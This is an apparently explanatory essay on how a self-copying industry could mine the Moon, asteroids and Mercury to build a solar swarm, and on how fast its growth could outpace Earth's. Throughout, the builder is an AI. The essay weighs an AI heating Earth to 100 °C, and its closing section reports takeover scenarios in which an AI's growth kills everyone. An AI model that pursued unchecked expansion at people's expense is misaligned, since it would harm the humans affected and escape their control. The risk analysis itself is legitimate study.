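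Lewicki, Graps and colleagues (2021), in *Furthering Asteroid Resource Utilization in the Next Decade through Technology Leadership*, write that most near-Earth asteroids are probably rubble piles, heaps of loose rock that barely hold together. As of 2020 no spacecraft had anchored itself to one. Digging might set off landslides, change the asteroid's shape or throw material into space. No theory yet predicts how loose rock behaves in such weak gravity.

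Two missions have shown how loose asteroid surfaces can be. In 2019 Japan's Hayabusa2 fired a two-kilogram copper projectile at the asteroid Ryugu and made a crater more than 14 metres wide. The next year, the sampling arm of NASA's OSIRIS-REx sank about half a metre into the asteroid Bennu with little resistance. This ground takes hardly any force to dig but gives a digging machine nothing to push against. A builder could avoid the problem by enclosing a small asteroid in a bag, though that would not work for one many kilometres across.

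### What the Moon and asteroids contain

Scientists know the Moon's composition much better than that of any asteroid. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kg of rock and soil, while Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx together returned 127 grams.

Project Dyson reports that lunar soil is 43 to 45 per cent oxygen by weight, all bound in minerals. About a fifth of the soil is silicon, and most of the rest is aluminium, iron, calcium and magnesium. Mirrors, glass and silicon cells need these elements in bulk. Carbon and nitrogen make up only about 0.01 per cent each, so getting one kilogram of carbon would take about ten tonnes of soil. Glass panels would therefore be a better choice there than plastic solar film like Binder's. Some craters near the poles contain ice and a little carbon, but nobody knows how much.

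Carbon-rich asteroids could make up for this shortage. The samples from Ryugu and Bennu contain about 4 to 5 per cent carbon and 0.2 per cent nitrogen. *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids* (Trigo-Rodríguez, Grèbol-Tomàs and colleagues, 2025) links both asteroids to the CI chondrites, a rare group of meteorites that water altered early in their history. With 4.5 per cent carbon, a similar asteroid 100 metres across would hold about 30,000 tonnes of it. A lunar industry could therefore take its bulk material from the Moon and import carbon and nitrogen from a few asteroids. Finding suitable asteroids may be slow, since Lewicki and colleagues expect only a few per cent of near-Earth objects to be rich in water-bearing minerals.

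The same water makes the metals harder to extract. Trigo-Rodríguez and colleagues measured 46 elements in 28 meteorites, nearly all of them carbon-rich. They argue that asteroids which stayed dry should contain most of their metal in pure form, whereas in wetter ones much of it has turned into oxides. They also found that rare earth elements, which are used in strong motor magnets, are 10 to 100 times as abundant in Earth's crust as in the meteorites, and that lunar rock has more of them too. Mining asteroids for these elements would therefore make little sense.

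Metallic asteroids supply iron and nickel. Sanchez and McInnes assume they are 88 per cent iron. Shubov notes that a factory in the belt could skip concentrating the ore because the metal is already in metallic form. Only about 4 per cent of near-Earth asteroids are metallic, but common stony ones are a useful substitute. One large group of stony meteorites contains about 16 per cent metallic iron by weight, which magnets might pull out of crushed rock.

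Estimates for individual asteroids can be badly wrong. Shubov counts Psyche, the largest metallic asteroid, as 10¹⁶ tonnes of nickel-rich steel. *Asteroid Mining to Sustain a Mars Colony* (Suriano, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) cites newer data suggesting that Psyche may be a mixture of metal and ordinary rock. A NASA spacecraft should settle the question after it arrives in 2029.

### Making oxygen and solar cells from lunar soil

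One of the most promising ways to process lunar soil is molten regolith electrolysis, which melts the soil and passes an electric current through it at about 1,600 °C. Oxygen bubbles off at one electrode, and a mixture of iron, silicon, titanium and aluminium collects at the other. The minerals don't need to be sorted first, so the method avoids one of Marinko's main objections to self-copying factories.

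Splitting silicon dioxide takes at least 32 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of silicon, more than ten times the energy needed to lift that kilogram off the Moon. The process also leaves the metals mixed together, so the factory has to separate them before it can make precise parts.

According to Project Dyson, researchers have extracted 70 to 90 per cent of the oxygen from simulated lunar soil made from Earth rock. That is 300 to 400 kg from each tonne of soil. A swarm needs little oxygen, but rockets can use it as propellant. Other groups have baked simulated soil into bricks about as strong as ordinary concrete. These bricks could serve as foundations for factories or mass drivers.

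Project Dyson puts the silicon from this process at 99 to 99.9 per cent pure, but solar cells for use in space may need 99.99 to 99.999 per cent. The rocket company Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had used the same kind of electrolysis to make solar cells from simulated soil, with silicon more than 99.999 per cent pure. It did not publish the cells' efficiency.

In 2025 researchers at the University of Potsdam melted simulated soil into glass and built perovskite cells on it, with an efficiency of about 10 per cent. The perovskite would come from Earth, but a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs only about two grams per square metre, far less than the glass underneath.

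Nobody appears to have run any of these processes on the Moon or an asteroid by late 2026. In February, Project Dyson rated lunar processing at 3 to 5 on a nine-step readiness scale, the stage of laboratory work and tests in simulated conditions. The closest thing to a demonstration was on Mars, where an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen between 2021 and 2023. The instrument extracted the oxygen from carbon dioxide in the Martian air, which is much easier to handle than molten rock.

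Simulated soil tests the chemistry reasonably well but the machinery less well, because bubbles rise more slowly through a melt in lunar gravity and real lunar dust is sharp and clings to equipment. The experiments make it likely that the Moon can supply oxygen, metal and glass, but they are little help in predicting how long a furnace would last there.

### Weak sunlight in the belt

In the asteroid belt, lifting material takes almost no energy, and cooling is easy. At 2.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, a flat black panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides reaches about −70 °C, compared with 60 °C at Earth's distance and 260 °C at Mercury's. Factories can also float far apart, so they don't block each other from radiating heat into space. Some writers would therefore switch to asteroids if industry on Mercury overheated.

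*Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* attributes only about 4.5 per cent of the asteroid belt's mass to small bodies and dust, and the rest to 301 large asteroids. To use all of Ceres, a builder would have to dig through a body 940 km across, but its gravity is so weak that machines could launch the material and process it elsewhere.

Cooling is easy in the asteroid belt, but sunlight is weak. At 2.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight is about a seventh as strong as at Earth and a forty-ninth as strong as at Mercury, so energy payback times and the shortest possible doubling times are longer by the same factors. A power system with an energy payback time of 30 days at Earth's distance could double in 21 days there, but it would need about five months in the belt and only three days near Mercury, if it could withstand the heat.

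Mirrors can recover much of this loss. Seven square metres of iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick could give one square metre of panel as much light as it would get at Earth's distance. The iron film would weigh about 55 grams, about half the weight of Binder's solar film. Weak sunlight is therefore a serious handicap for the first machines, but less of one for an industry that can make very thin mirrors.

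Shubov expects colonies in the belt to use nuclear power instead. This would work for a seed that brought its fuel from Earth but could not support much growth. Carbon-rich meteorites contain only about 40 parts per billion of uranium and thorium combined. Even reactors that split all of those atoms would get roughly 3 MJ of heat from each kilogram of rock, and simple aluminium smelting takes 80 MJ of electricity per kilogram of metal. Only fusion or sunlight could power an industry that used up the whole belt.

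### Moving material towards the Sun

A builder would have to move the belt's material closer to the Sun to make a good swarm from it. A complete sphere at the belt's distance, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, would have 49 times the area of one at Mercury's distance. The whole belt spread over that sphere would amount to 1.2 grams per square metre instead of 57. Sunlight would push a mirror that thin out of its orbit if it faced the Sun.

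The simplest route from the middle of the asteroid belt to Mercury's distance from the Sun takes two changes of speed. Material first has to slow down by about 9 km/s so that it falls inwards. When it reaches Mercury's distance nearly a year later, it has to lose another 15.5 km/s to settle into a circular orbit, for a total of about 24.5 km/s. Stopping at Earth's distance would take a total of 11 km/s.

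Chemical rockets cannot do this on a large scale. Even the best, with an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, would burn about 260 kg of propellant to move one kilogram to Mercury's distance. They also struggle with much shorter trips. Suriano and colleagues found no metallic asteroids more than 500 metres across that a ship like Starship could visit from a low orbit around Mars and return from on one load of propellant. Most such trips require a total velocity change of 10 to 12.8 km/s, but the ship can manage only 6.4 km/s. The researchers propose stopping at a carbon-rich asteroid on the way back to make more propellant, which would put 122 metallic asteroids within reach.

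Electric engines would use less propellant. Their thrust is so low that they have to spiral inwards, which raises the delta-v to about 30 km/s, but with an exhaust speed of 30 km/s they would still use only about 1.7 kg of propellant per kilogram moved.

A mass driver on Ceres could provide the first change of speed without propellant. It would use about 41 MJ per kilogram, more than four times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off Mercury. If it accelerated the cargo at 100 times Earth's gravity, the track would be 42 km long. A catcher at the destination would then have to catch the cargo at 15.5 km/s. The catcher could in principle turn much of that motion into electricity, because material gives up energy as it moves closer to the Sun, but a small mistake would destroy both the catcher and the cargo.

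The cheapest option is for the foil to sail there. A mirror that tilts as it orbits can use the pressure of sunlight to slow itself down, so it gradually spirals inwards without any propellant. For a perfect mirror held at the best angle,

travel time in years ≈ 0.38 × areal density in grams per square metre

The bare iron film, at 7.9 grams per square metre, would take about three years to travel from the middle of the belt to Mercury's distance from the Sun. The trip would take 21 years at 57 grams per square metre and 38 years at 100 grams. Solar cells would need some mirror film attached to steer them, because sunlight pushes a black, light-absorbing surface only straight away from the Sun.

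A fast-growing industry would lose a lot of growth to this delay. If it doubles every year, the resources it puts into a foil could have grown eightfold in the three years the foil takes to arrive. A sensible builder would therefore keep its early collectors in the belt, where they could immediately power more factories, and send foil inwards only when growth was nearly over.

### When the belt runs out

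The asteroid belt's small mass limits how much a builder can make from it. Digging up the Moon to an average depth of 25 km would yield as much material as the whole belt. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* estimates that the belt was once 150 to 250 times heavier, making it at least as massive as Mercury, but Jupiter's gravity threw nearly all of it out. The same paper estimates that the near-Earth asteroids and two groups that orbit farther out, the Hildas and Jupiter's Trojans, together have about 11 per cent of the belt's present mass, so they would add little.

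Starting from a seed of 100 tonnes, an industry would use up the near-Earth asteroids after 39 doublings, the asteroid belt after 54, the Moon after 59 and Mercury after 61. If the industry doubled every year, choosing the Moon over the belt would allow only five more years of growth. But compared with the belt, the Moon could supply 30 times as many collectors of the same weight, and Mercury nearly 140 times as many.

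## Taking Mercury apart

Most plans for a complete swarm start with Mercury, which has more material than the Moon and the asteroids together. Sunlight there is almost seven times as strong as at Earth, and lifting a kilogram out of the planet's gravity takes only 9 megajoules (MJ). Mercury has no air, so a mass driver could launch cargo into space from the ground. About 70 per cent of the planet is metal. Anything launched from Mercury is already close to the Sun, where a complete swarm needs far less material.

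The same position makes Mercury hard to reach. A spacecraft from Earth gains speed as it falls towards the Sun and must slow down on arrival without an atmosphere to help. Smith puts the speed change needed to enter orbit at 12.58 km/s, compared with 2.83 km/s for Mars. Greenwood (2026), in *Spacecraft reaches Mercury after eight-year, 6-billion-mile journey*, cites the European Space Agency's estimate that entering a stable orbit around Mercury takes more energy than sending a craft to Pluto. BepiColombo, the European and Japanese mission Greenwood describes, used nine flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury to adjust its course and speed before entering orbit on 21 November 2026. Gough (2026), in *After More Than 8 Years and Nine Flybys, Bepi-Colombo is Orbiting Mercury*, attributes a delay of nearly a year to a fault in its electric propulsion.

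An AI in a hurry could take a direct route to Mercury in about three and a half months. The speed change from low Earth orbit to Mercury's surface would be about 16 km/s. With engines like Starship's, every tonne landed would require at least 75 tonnes in low orbit, 15 times as much as for the Moon. A seed and lander weighing 200 tonnes together would need at least 100 Starship launches, about as many as the 1,000-tonne lunar seed described earlier.

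### Mercury's composition

Nearly everything known about Mercury's composition comes from MESSENGER, a NASA probe that orbited the planet from 2011 to 2015. MESSENGER detected X-rays and gamma rays from the rock. *The Chemical Composition of Mercury* (Nittler, Chabot and colleagues, 2017) explains that these come from the top few tens of centimetres at most. Scientists infer what lies deeper from the planet's density, gravity and rotation. BepiColombo should add a great deal, but its main science phase begins only in April 2027.

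On that evidence, the metal core makes up 69 to 77 per cent of Mercury's mass. Not all of the metal is iron, which *Physicochemical Controls on the Compositions of the Earth and Planets* (2025) puts at about 60 per cent of the whole planet. Nittler and colleagues think the core probably also contains silicon, and consider amounts from zero to 25 per cent. Even at 25 per cent, the core and the rock together would hold only about two thirds of the silicon that Peters's swarm needs, so Mercury alone could not supply that design.

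Mercury's core lies under about 400 km of rock. A builder would have to strip off that rock to reach the iron, because the pressure at the bottom of a shaft would be about 55,000 times that of Earth's atmosphere and the outer core is molten. Rock makes up nearly 30 per cent of the planet, so an industry that kept doubling would have less than two doublings left when it reached the iron. Until then it would have to make nearly all of its collectors from the magnesium, aluminium and silicon in the rock.

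Mercury's rock has at least ten times as much chlorine and sodium as the Moon's. That would suit a factory like Ellery's, which uses chlorine compounds to extract metals and has to replace any it loses. The amount of carbon is less certain than earlier figures suggest. MESSENGER's gamma-ray data gave an average of 1.4 per cent with a large margin of error, and *A diamond-bearing core-mantle boundary on Mercury* cites a newer analysis that puts it below 1 per cent. Even half a per cent would be about 50 times as much as in lunar soil.

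Mercury's main shortage is hydrogen. Ice, which contains hydrogen, survives only in polar craters that sunlight never reaches, perhaps along with some organic compounds. A seed would probably start near a pole anyway. Mercury's axis hardly tilts, so high ground near the poles is in sunlight most of the time. Elsewhere the ground reaches 449 °C by day and −170 °C by night, and each night lasts 88 Earth days.

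### Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years

The best-known timetable for dismantling Mercury is the one by Armstrong and Sandberg, who drew on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury. They make five assumptions:

- The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes on refining or turns into waste heat.
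- Turning the material into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet is suitable for making collectors.

The new collectors send their power back to Mercury, where it lifts more material. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

Under these assumptions, a square metre of collector near Mercury delivers about 3,000 watts. A tenth of this, 300 watts, lifts one kilogram about every eight hours. A square metre of collector weighs 3.92 kg and half of the lifted material is waste, so the builders must spend 65 hours lifting 7.84 kg to make another square metre.

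Each collector could therefore lift the material for about 675 more like it in five years. The first square kilometre would supply 3 gigawatts and lift 2,900 tonnes a day. After five years, only the earliest of the collectors made from this material would be ready. The energy needed to lift the material hardly slows growth, and nearly all of each cycle is spent waiting for collectors to come into service.

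If k is the number of new collectors that each working one lifts material for in a year, here about 135, then the swarm settles into steady growth at a rate λ given by

λ = k × e^(−λ × delay)

A five-year delay gives a rate of 0.98 per year, or a doubling time of eight and a half months. The table shows how the delay changes the result. Times run from the first panels until the last of Mercury's matter leaves, and they allow for gravity weakening as the planet shrinks.

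| Delay before material becomes a working collector | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 62 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 35 years |
| 2 years | 4 months | 17 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 20 months |

The time in the five-year row is four years longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's answer, probably because of some detail they do not spell out. Doubling k would be enough to close the gap, but that is a small saving for twice the energy. Cutting the delay from five years to one saves 25 years.

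People on internet forums have suggested faster schedules. One commenter correctly calculated that a colony starting at a million tonnes and doubling every month would need 48 doublings, or about four years. The commenter noted that this ignores limits such as heat. Another user mistook the five-year delay for the doubling time and called it extremely conservative, but the doubling time in the loop is already well under a year. Others doubted that any machine could copy itself fast enough, and one put the chance that this is physically impossible at 80 per cent.

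An older criticism is that the project would waste energy. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports an estimate by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp that the collectors would take 174 years to generate as much energy as was used to dismantle the planet. If that energy is Mercury's binding energy, 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the estimate implies a swarm that delivers less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete swarm with Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency would generate that much energy in four hours.

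A more serious gap in the loop is that it includes only collectors. A site that launches 2,900 tonnes a day needs diggers, refineries and mass drivers from the start, and their numbers must grow as fast as the swarm. A co-author of the paper later wrote online that working out how many of each machine to build at each moment was his "main headache". Over the final four years of disassembly, Mercury's surface would have to retreat by an average of 70 metres an hour.

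The loop is also less established than its frequent citation suggests. It appears in a March 2013 version of the paper. A reader who compared that version with the journal version found that the latter shortens the whole section on launching, including the part on Mercury, to one paragraph.

### Sending the power to Mercury

Near the end of the loop, the swarm would send about 6 × 10²³ watts to Mercury. One online critic argued that this is physically impossible. Mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, they would heat an object above the Sun's temperature, and an engine running between the two would be a perpetual motion machine. The critic concluded that the swarm could focus at most about 10¹⁵ watts on Mercury.

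The principle is correct for mirrors, but the figure is far too low because the critic took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's, when it is 285 times. The limit is the Sun's output multiplied by the square of the ratio of Mercury's radius to the Sun's, which gives 4.7 × 10²¹ watts. This is still less than a hundredth of what the loop needs.

The author replied that the design does not depend on focusing sunlight, because the collectors would turn it into electricity and could beam the power to Mercury as microwaves. The critic wrongly answered that the second law of thermodynamics rules out any method of concentrating the power. The collectors radiate much of the energy into space as low-temperature heat, which allows the electricity they produce to heat a small target to any temperature. Laboratories already use electricity to make plasmas hotter than the Sun's surface.

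The design therefore breaks no law of physics, but Mercury's surface would have to receive an average of nearly 8 gigawatts per square metre. This is about 120 times the intensity of light at the Sun's surface, and any equipment receiving it would have to turn almost none of it into heat.

### How fast Mercury can lose heat

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on the blog The Quantum Milkman, calculates how hot Mercury's surface would get. A hot surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its absolute temperature and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The loop never sends that much power, but at its peak, with nine tenths of the power becoming heat, the surface would still reach nearly 19,000 kelvin, more than three times as hot as the Sun's surface.

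The essay then turns the calculation round. If a builder keeps the surface at a temperature its machines can survive, and lifting material releases as much waste heat as the lifting energy itself, then

shortest time = binding energy / (surface area × σT⁴)

The second column of the table uses this formula. The third uses Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that only a tenth of the power lifts material and the rest becomes heat on the planet.

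| Surface temperature | Waste heat equal to lifting energy | Nine times as much waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 50 years | 470 years |

Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000, so launchers in the bottom two rows would have to work on lava or in metal vapour. The most heat-resistant material the essay mentions, a compound of tantalum, hafnium and carbon, melts at about 4,000 kelvin. Even 1,000 kelvin is nearly 300 degrees above Mercury's present daytime maximum and far too hot for ordinary electronics.

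The formula also underestimates the times, because it ignores that Mercury's surface shrinks as the planet is taken apart. For a planet of uniform density held at a constant temperature, correcting for this makes every time in the table five thirds as long, so 840 years becomes 1,400.

Mercury's own heat adds to the problem. *Resistivity of solid and liquid Fe–Ni–Si* gives temperatures of 1,800 to 2,100 kelvin at the top of the core and 2,200 to 2,500 at the boundary of the solid inner core. The planet therefore stores roughly 4 × 10²⁹ joules of heat, over a fifth of its binding energy. Armstrong and Sandberg say the core would be difficult to cool and suggest that a builder might use its heat for power. Material launched hot could also cool in space, so not all of this heat would have to leave through the planet's surface.

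Heat would stop the loop's growth long before the builders had removed much of Mercury. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the surface would reach 1,000 kelvin after about 23 years, when only about four millionths of the planet had been removed. The builders could keep working after that, but adding collectors would no longer speed up the work.

### Keeping the heat off the planet

The best way round the limit is to release less heat on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of one tenth covers refining as well as lifting, and a builder could refine the material in orbit, where factories can spread out and radiate freely. Mercury would then have to shed only the heat from receiving power, digging and launching. For each joule of lifting energy, the waste heat is

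waste heat = 1 / efficiency − 1

Each joule of useful work produces 9 joules of waste heat at 10 per cent efficiency, 1 joule at 50 per cent and about 0.11 at 90 per cent. Raising the efficiency from 50 to 90 per cent therefore makes the work nine times as fast at the same temperature. At 99 per cent, dismantling the whole planet at 1,000 kelvin would take about 140 years, or 230 after correcting for its shrinking surface.

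Armstrong and Sandberg write that electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory be almost 100 per cent efficient, but they assume only 50 per cent for their own probes. Keeping the superconductors cold, at 77 kelvin when the ground is at 1,000 kelvin, takes at least 12 joules of work for every joule of heat that leaks in, and that work produces more heat. Crushing rock finely also takes tens of kilojoules per kilogram, which alone is close to 1 per cent of the lifting energy. An overall efficiency of 90 per cent is therefore ambitious but conceivable, while 99 per cent looks very optimistic.

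Another suggestion is to store the waste heat inside Mercury. Warming the whole planet by 1,000 degrees would absorb only about 9 per cent of its binding energy, and the heat could not spread through the whole planet in time. Based on the figure in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* for how easily heat moves through rock, it would travel about 25 metres in a decade.

Radiators above the surface would help more. The essay suggests supporting them on orbital rings, which are bands of fast-moving material that circle a planet and can hold up a stationary platform. Ten times the radiating area at the same temperature would cut all the times in the table by a factor of ten. The difficulty is carrying the heat up to the radiators. This would take a vast network of pumps and pipes, which the builders would have to keep moving as they dug away the ground beneath it.

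A stranger idea in the essay is to throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy satellite passing at close to escape speed would catch it. The collision would release about 9 MJ of heat per kilogram of rock, nearly all of it in the satellite, which could cool in space. A satellite 100 times heavier than its load would warm by about 180 degrees on each pass. It would also slow down, and getting it back up to speed would take power supplied in orbit. The essay leaves open how the satellite would survive the impacts, but the method addresses the heat limit because most of the lifting no longer happens on the planet.

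### Spinning, boiling and smashing

Dyson proposed taking a planet apart by spinning it with electric currents. Mercury would have to rotate once every 85 minutes, instead of once every 59 days, before material at its equator began to lift off. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, Dyson described the planet flattening into a disc. *Disassembling Mercury* predicts that it would instead bulge and split into two bodies.

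Spinning Mercury fast enough to shed material would take about 6 × 10²⁹ joules, a third of the planet's binding energy, before any material came free. The windings that Freitas describes would lie on the surface and heat it. Even if only a tenth of the supplied energy became heat, a surface at 1,000 kelvin would take about 500 years to radiate it away. The method would replace the mass drivers, but heat would still limit how fast the planet could be taken apart.

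*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also considers spinning the planet by shining light on one side of it. With the Sun's entire output, this would take about 11 years. Light gives very little of its energy to whatever it pushes, so only about one part in 200,000 would go into Mercury's rotation, and the surface would have to reflect almost all the rest. If it absorbed just 0.01 per cent of the light, it would reach nearly 10,000 kelvin, so this approach makes the heat problem worse.

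The builder could let the planet melt and boil. At the 97,000 kelvin produced by the Sun's full output, iron atoms would move at an average of 6 km/s, well above Mercury's escape speed of 4.25 km/s. But this needs a swarm that is almost finished, and somebody would still have to collect the atoms scattered around the Sun. Boiling is therefore a poor way to get building material, though it could help to clear away a planet.

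The essay describes using antimatter to blast off large quantities of rock, then waiting for the surface to cool before the next blast. No machinery would have to survive on the ground, so the planet could be much hotter between blasts than machines could tolerate. However, its heat would still have to radiate away, and making the antimatter would take far more energy than the explosions released.

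Another suggestion was to crash Ceres into Mercury. Ceres would arrive at about 16 km/s with 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules of kinetic energy, equal to 7 per cent of Mercury's binding energy. Much of that energy would become heat, so the collision would free only a small part of the planet and leave the rest covered in molten rock.

### Taking only the outer layers

A builder can avoid most of the problem by not taking the whole planet. Removing a small fraction α of a uniform body takes a share

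1 − (1 − α)^(5/3) ≈ 5α/3

of its binding energy. For 1 per cent of Mercury, that is about a sixtieth. It is more than 1 per cent because the outer layers have the farthest to climb out of the planet's gravity.

This table gives the shortest times at a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin. The efficiencies cover everything done on the planet, and the second column assumes all the lifted material becomes part of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

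| Share of Mercury lifted | Swarm mass per m² | 10% efficient | 50% efficient | 90% efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 7.8 kg | 120,000 years | 13,000 years | 1,500 years |
| 10% | 780 g | 19,000 years | 2,200 years | 240 years |
| 1% | 78 g | 2,000 years | 220 years | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 7.8 g | 200 years | 22 years | 2.5 years |

The outer 15 km or so of Mercury, all of it crust, makes up one per cent of the planet. By Smith's figures, silicon, magnesium and aluminium account for 46 per cent of that crust. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the material is usable, which would require the builder to use nearly all of these three elements and a little of something else. The swarm would then weigh 39 grams per square metre, about as much as kitchen foil.

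With the original five-year delay, 90 per cent efficiency on the ground and refining in orbit, such a swarm would take about 45 years from the first panels to the last collector. Growth would take the first 15 or 16 years, and the surface would then stay at its heat limit for about 25. The last load would need another five years to become collectors. Cutting the delay to one year would reduce the total only to about 30 years, because heat would then limit the rate. A swarm with a tenth of that mass, close to the thin foils that one of the authors now prefers, would take around 20 years with the five-year delay.

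These dates are still optimistic. Machines covering the entire planet would have to remove about seven centimetres of ground an hour while standing on rock at over 700 °C. If the machines could tolerate no more than 449 °C, today's daytime maximum, the 25 years at the heat limit would become about 90. Nobody has designed a mass driver or a power receiver for either temperature.

Smaller bodies cool much more easily. Binding energy grows with the fifth power of a body's radius and surface area with the square, so for bodies of similar density the time needed to shed the heat grows with the cube. If waste heat equals lifting energy and the surface is at 1,000 kelvin, taking apart the whole Moon would take about 1,800 years and Ceres about 15. In the online reply about focusing sunlight, the paper's author gave the possibility that removing waste heat might slow concentrated mining as another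 reason to work at many places in the asteroid belt. But the whole belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, so asteroids would not make up for leaving the rest of the planet in place.

A builder could also take the other 99 per cent of Mercury, but not in 31 years. At 1,000 kelvin and 90 per cent efficiency, this would take about 2,500 years, allowing for the planet's shrinking surface. The thin swarm would be complete and producing power for almost all of that time.

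## Putting the sources in order

Which source an AI would use first depends less on the source's mass than on how soon industry could grow there. That depends mostly on the industry's starting capacity, its doubling time, the capacity at which it has to stop growing, and the delay before it produces anything.

### Four quantities for each source

People have made about 10¹⁵ kg of objects on Earth, mostly concrete and gravel in buildings and roads. A 100-tonne seed would have to double 33 times to match that. But a seed consists of machines that can make things, so it should be compared only with Earth's machinery. If machinery accounts for 1 per cent of the total, Earth has 10¹³ kg of it and a lead of 27 doublings.

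Comparing power gives a similar answer. If solar arrays like those on SpaceX's newest satellites made up a tenth of the seed's mass, they would generate about 570 kilowatts. The world uses 20.5 terawatts, so the seed's power would have to double about 25 times to match it.

In the table, the starting capacity for each place in space is what a builder could deliver there with the same launches that would land 100 tonnes on the Moon. Ceilings are measured in doublings above 100 tonnes.

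| Source | Starting capacity | Doubling time | Ceiling (doublings) | Delay before first output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10 billion tonnes | about a year with today's methods | 37 to 42 | none |
| Moon | 100 tonnes | unproven; NASA's 1980 design aimed for a year | 59 | days of travel, plus setting up |
| Near-Earth asteroids | 80 to 180 tonnes | unproven | 39 | months to a year or more, plus setting up |
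| Asteroid belt | about 30 tonnes | unproven; energy payback about seven times as long as at Earth's distance | 54 | 9 to 18 months, plus setting up |
| Mercury | about 7 tonnes | unproven; energy payback about a seventh as long as at Earth's distance | 61 | at least three and a half months, plus setting up |

Heat determines Earth's ceiling. The lower figure assumes 12 °C of warming and the higher one assumes a surface at 100 °C. The other ceilings depend on mass, but heat would slow mining on the Moon and Mercury before the material ran out. If half the energy used on the Moon became waste heat and its surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, an industry there could double every year for about 48 years. After that, it could only mine at a steady rate.

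Mercury's small seed puts it only four doublings behind the Moon, a gap that faster growth could close. If industry doubled every nine months on Mercury and every year on the Moon, Mercury's would overtake the Moon's after 12 years.

Long construction times add to the delay but need not slow later growth much. In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 paper *The industrial explosion*, a critic objected that a new mine takes more than a decade of exploration and study, then over four years of planning and construction. A co-author replied that if construction takes three years, a builder whose robots double every year can start eight times as many mines in each round as in the last. This works if the builder plans ahead and suitable deposits exist. For the same reason, Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows quickly despite its five-year delay.

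### When a space industry overtakes Earth's

Let L be Earth's lead in doublings, D the delay before the seed starts growing, and T(Earth) and T(space) the two doubling times. While both industries are growing, the one in space catches up after

time = (L + D/T(space)) / (1/T(space) − 1/T(Earth))

This has an answer only if the space industry doubles faster. If Earth's industry stops after C more doublings, the space industry will pass it eventually even if it grows slowly. When that happens after Earth has stopped, the time is

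time = D + T(space) × (L + C)

The table assumes that Earth's industry starts 27 doublings ahead of a 100-tonne seed and doubles every year, and that there is no delay. In the last three columns, Earth's industry stops growing after ten more doublings, at 12 °C of warming.

| Doubling time in space | No ceiling on Earth, 100-tonne seed | Ceiling, 100-tonne seed | Ceiling, 10,000-tonne seed | Ceiling, million-tonne seed |
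|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 years | 18.5 years | 15 years | 11.5 years |
| 1 year | never | 37 years | 30 years | 23 years |
| 2 years | never | 74 years | 60 years | 46 years |

An AI willing to heat Earth's surface to 100 °C would get about five more doublings on Earth. If growth in space doubled every year, this would delay the point at which space overtakes Earth by only five years. Once growth on Earth has stopped, each year of delay in starting the seed in space also delays that point by a year. Starting the seed could take perhaps 20 years longer if the builder followed the cheapest version of Metzger's lunar model.

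The doubling time in space has the largest effect on when machinery there overtakes Earth's. Cutting it from a year to six months brings that date forward by 18.5 years. To save as much time with a heavier seed, a builder would have to land 37 million tonnes instead of 100. A tenfold error in the estimate of Earth's machinery shifts the date by little more than three doublings.

The doubling time might also shrink as the industry gains experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, based on how costs have fallen in other industries, that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings in their number. Suppose a space industry starts at one doubling a year, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings until the doubling time reaches the 16 days that Binder calculates for solar film. It would complete its 37 doublings in less than six years.

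That is probably too optimistic. The cost data come from human industries, most of which improved over decades. In the online discussion, the author agreed that learning might level off near the limits of a given technology until research produced a new one.

Earth's industry may also have less room to learn than the paper suggests. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a twentieth of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots. Companies have built fewer than 100,000 so far, which leaves room for 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the number built, robots would end up growing about a thousand times as fast as at the start. But those robots would need 10¹⁶ watts, which is only nine doublings above the world's present energy use. If power stations learned at the same rate, they would end up growing only eight times as fast, doubling about every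 six and a half weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold back the rest.

The limits on growth speed come from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader objected that an AI might design something faster, and the author conceded that the estimate could be wrong in either direction, since fruit flies can't rebuild an economy.

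### Earth first, Earth as a base, or an early seed in space

Some people expect an AI to use Earth first because its matter is closest. Newcomers who ask why a hostile AI would not leave for space are commonly told that it could expand into space and use Earth at the same time, and would have no reason to pass up the planet it started on. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly writes that if an AI had no reason to keep people alive, its industrial growth would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or by taking apart living things or the planet itself.

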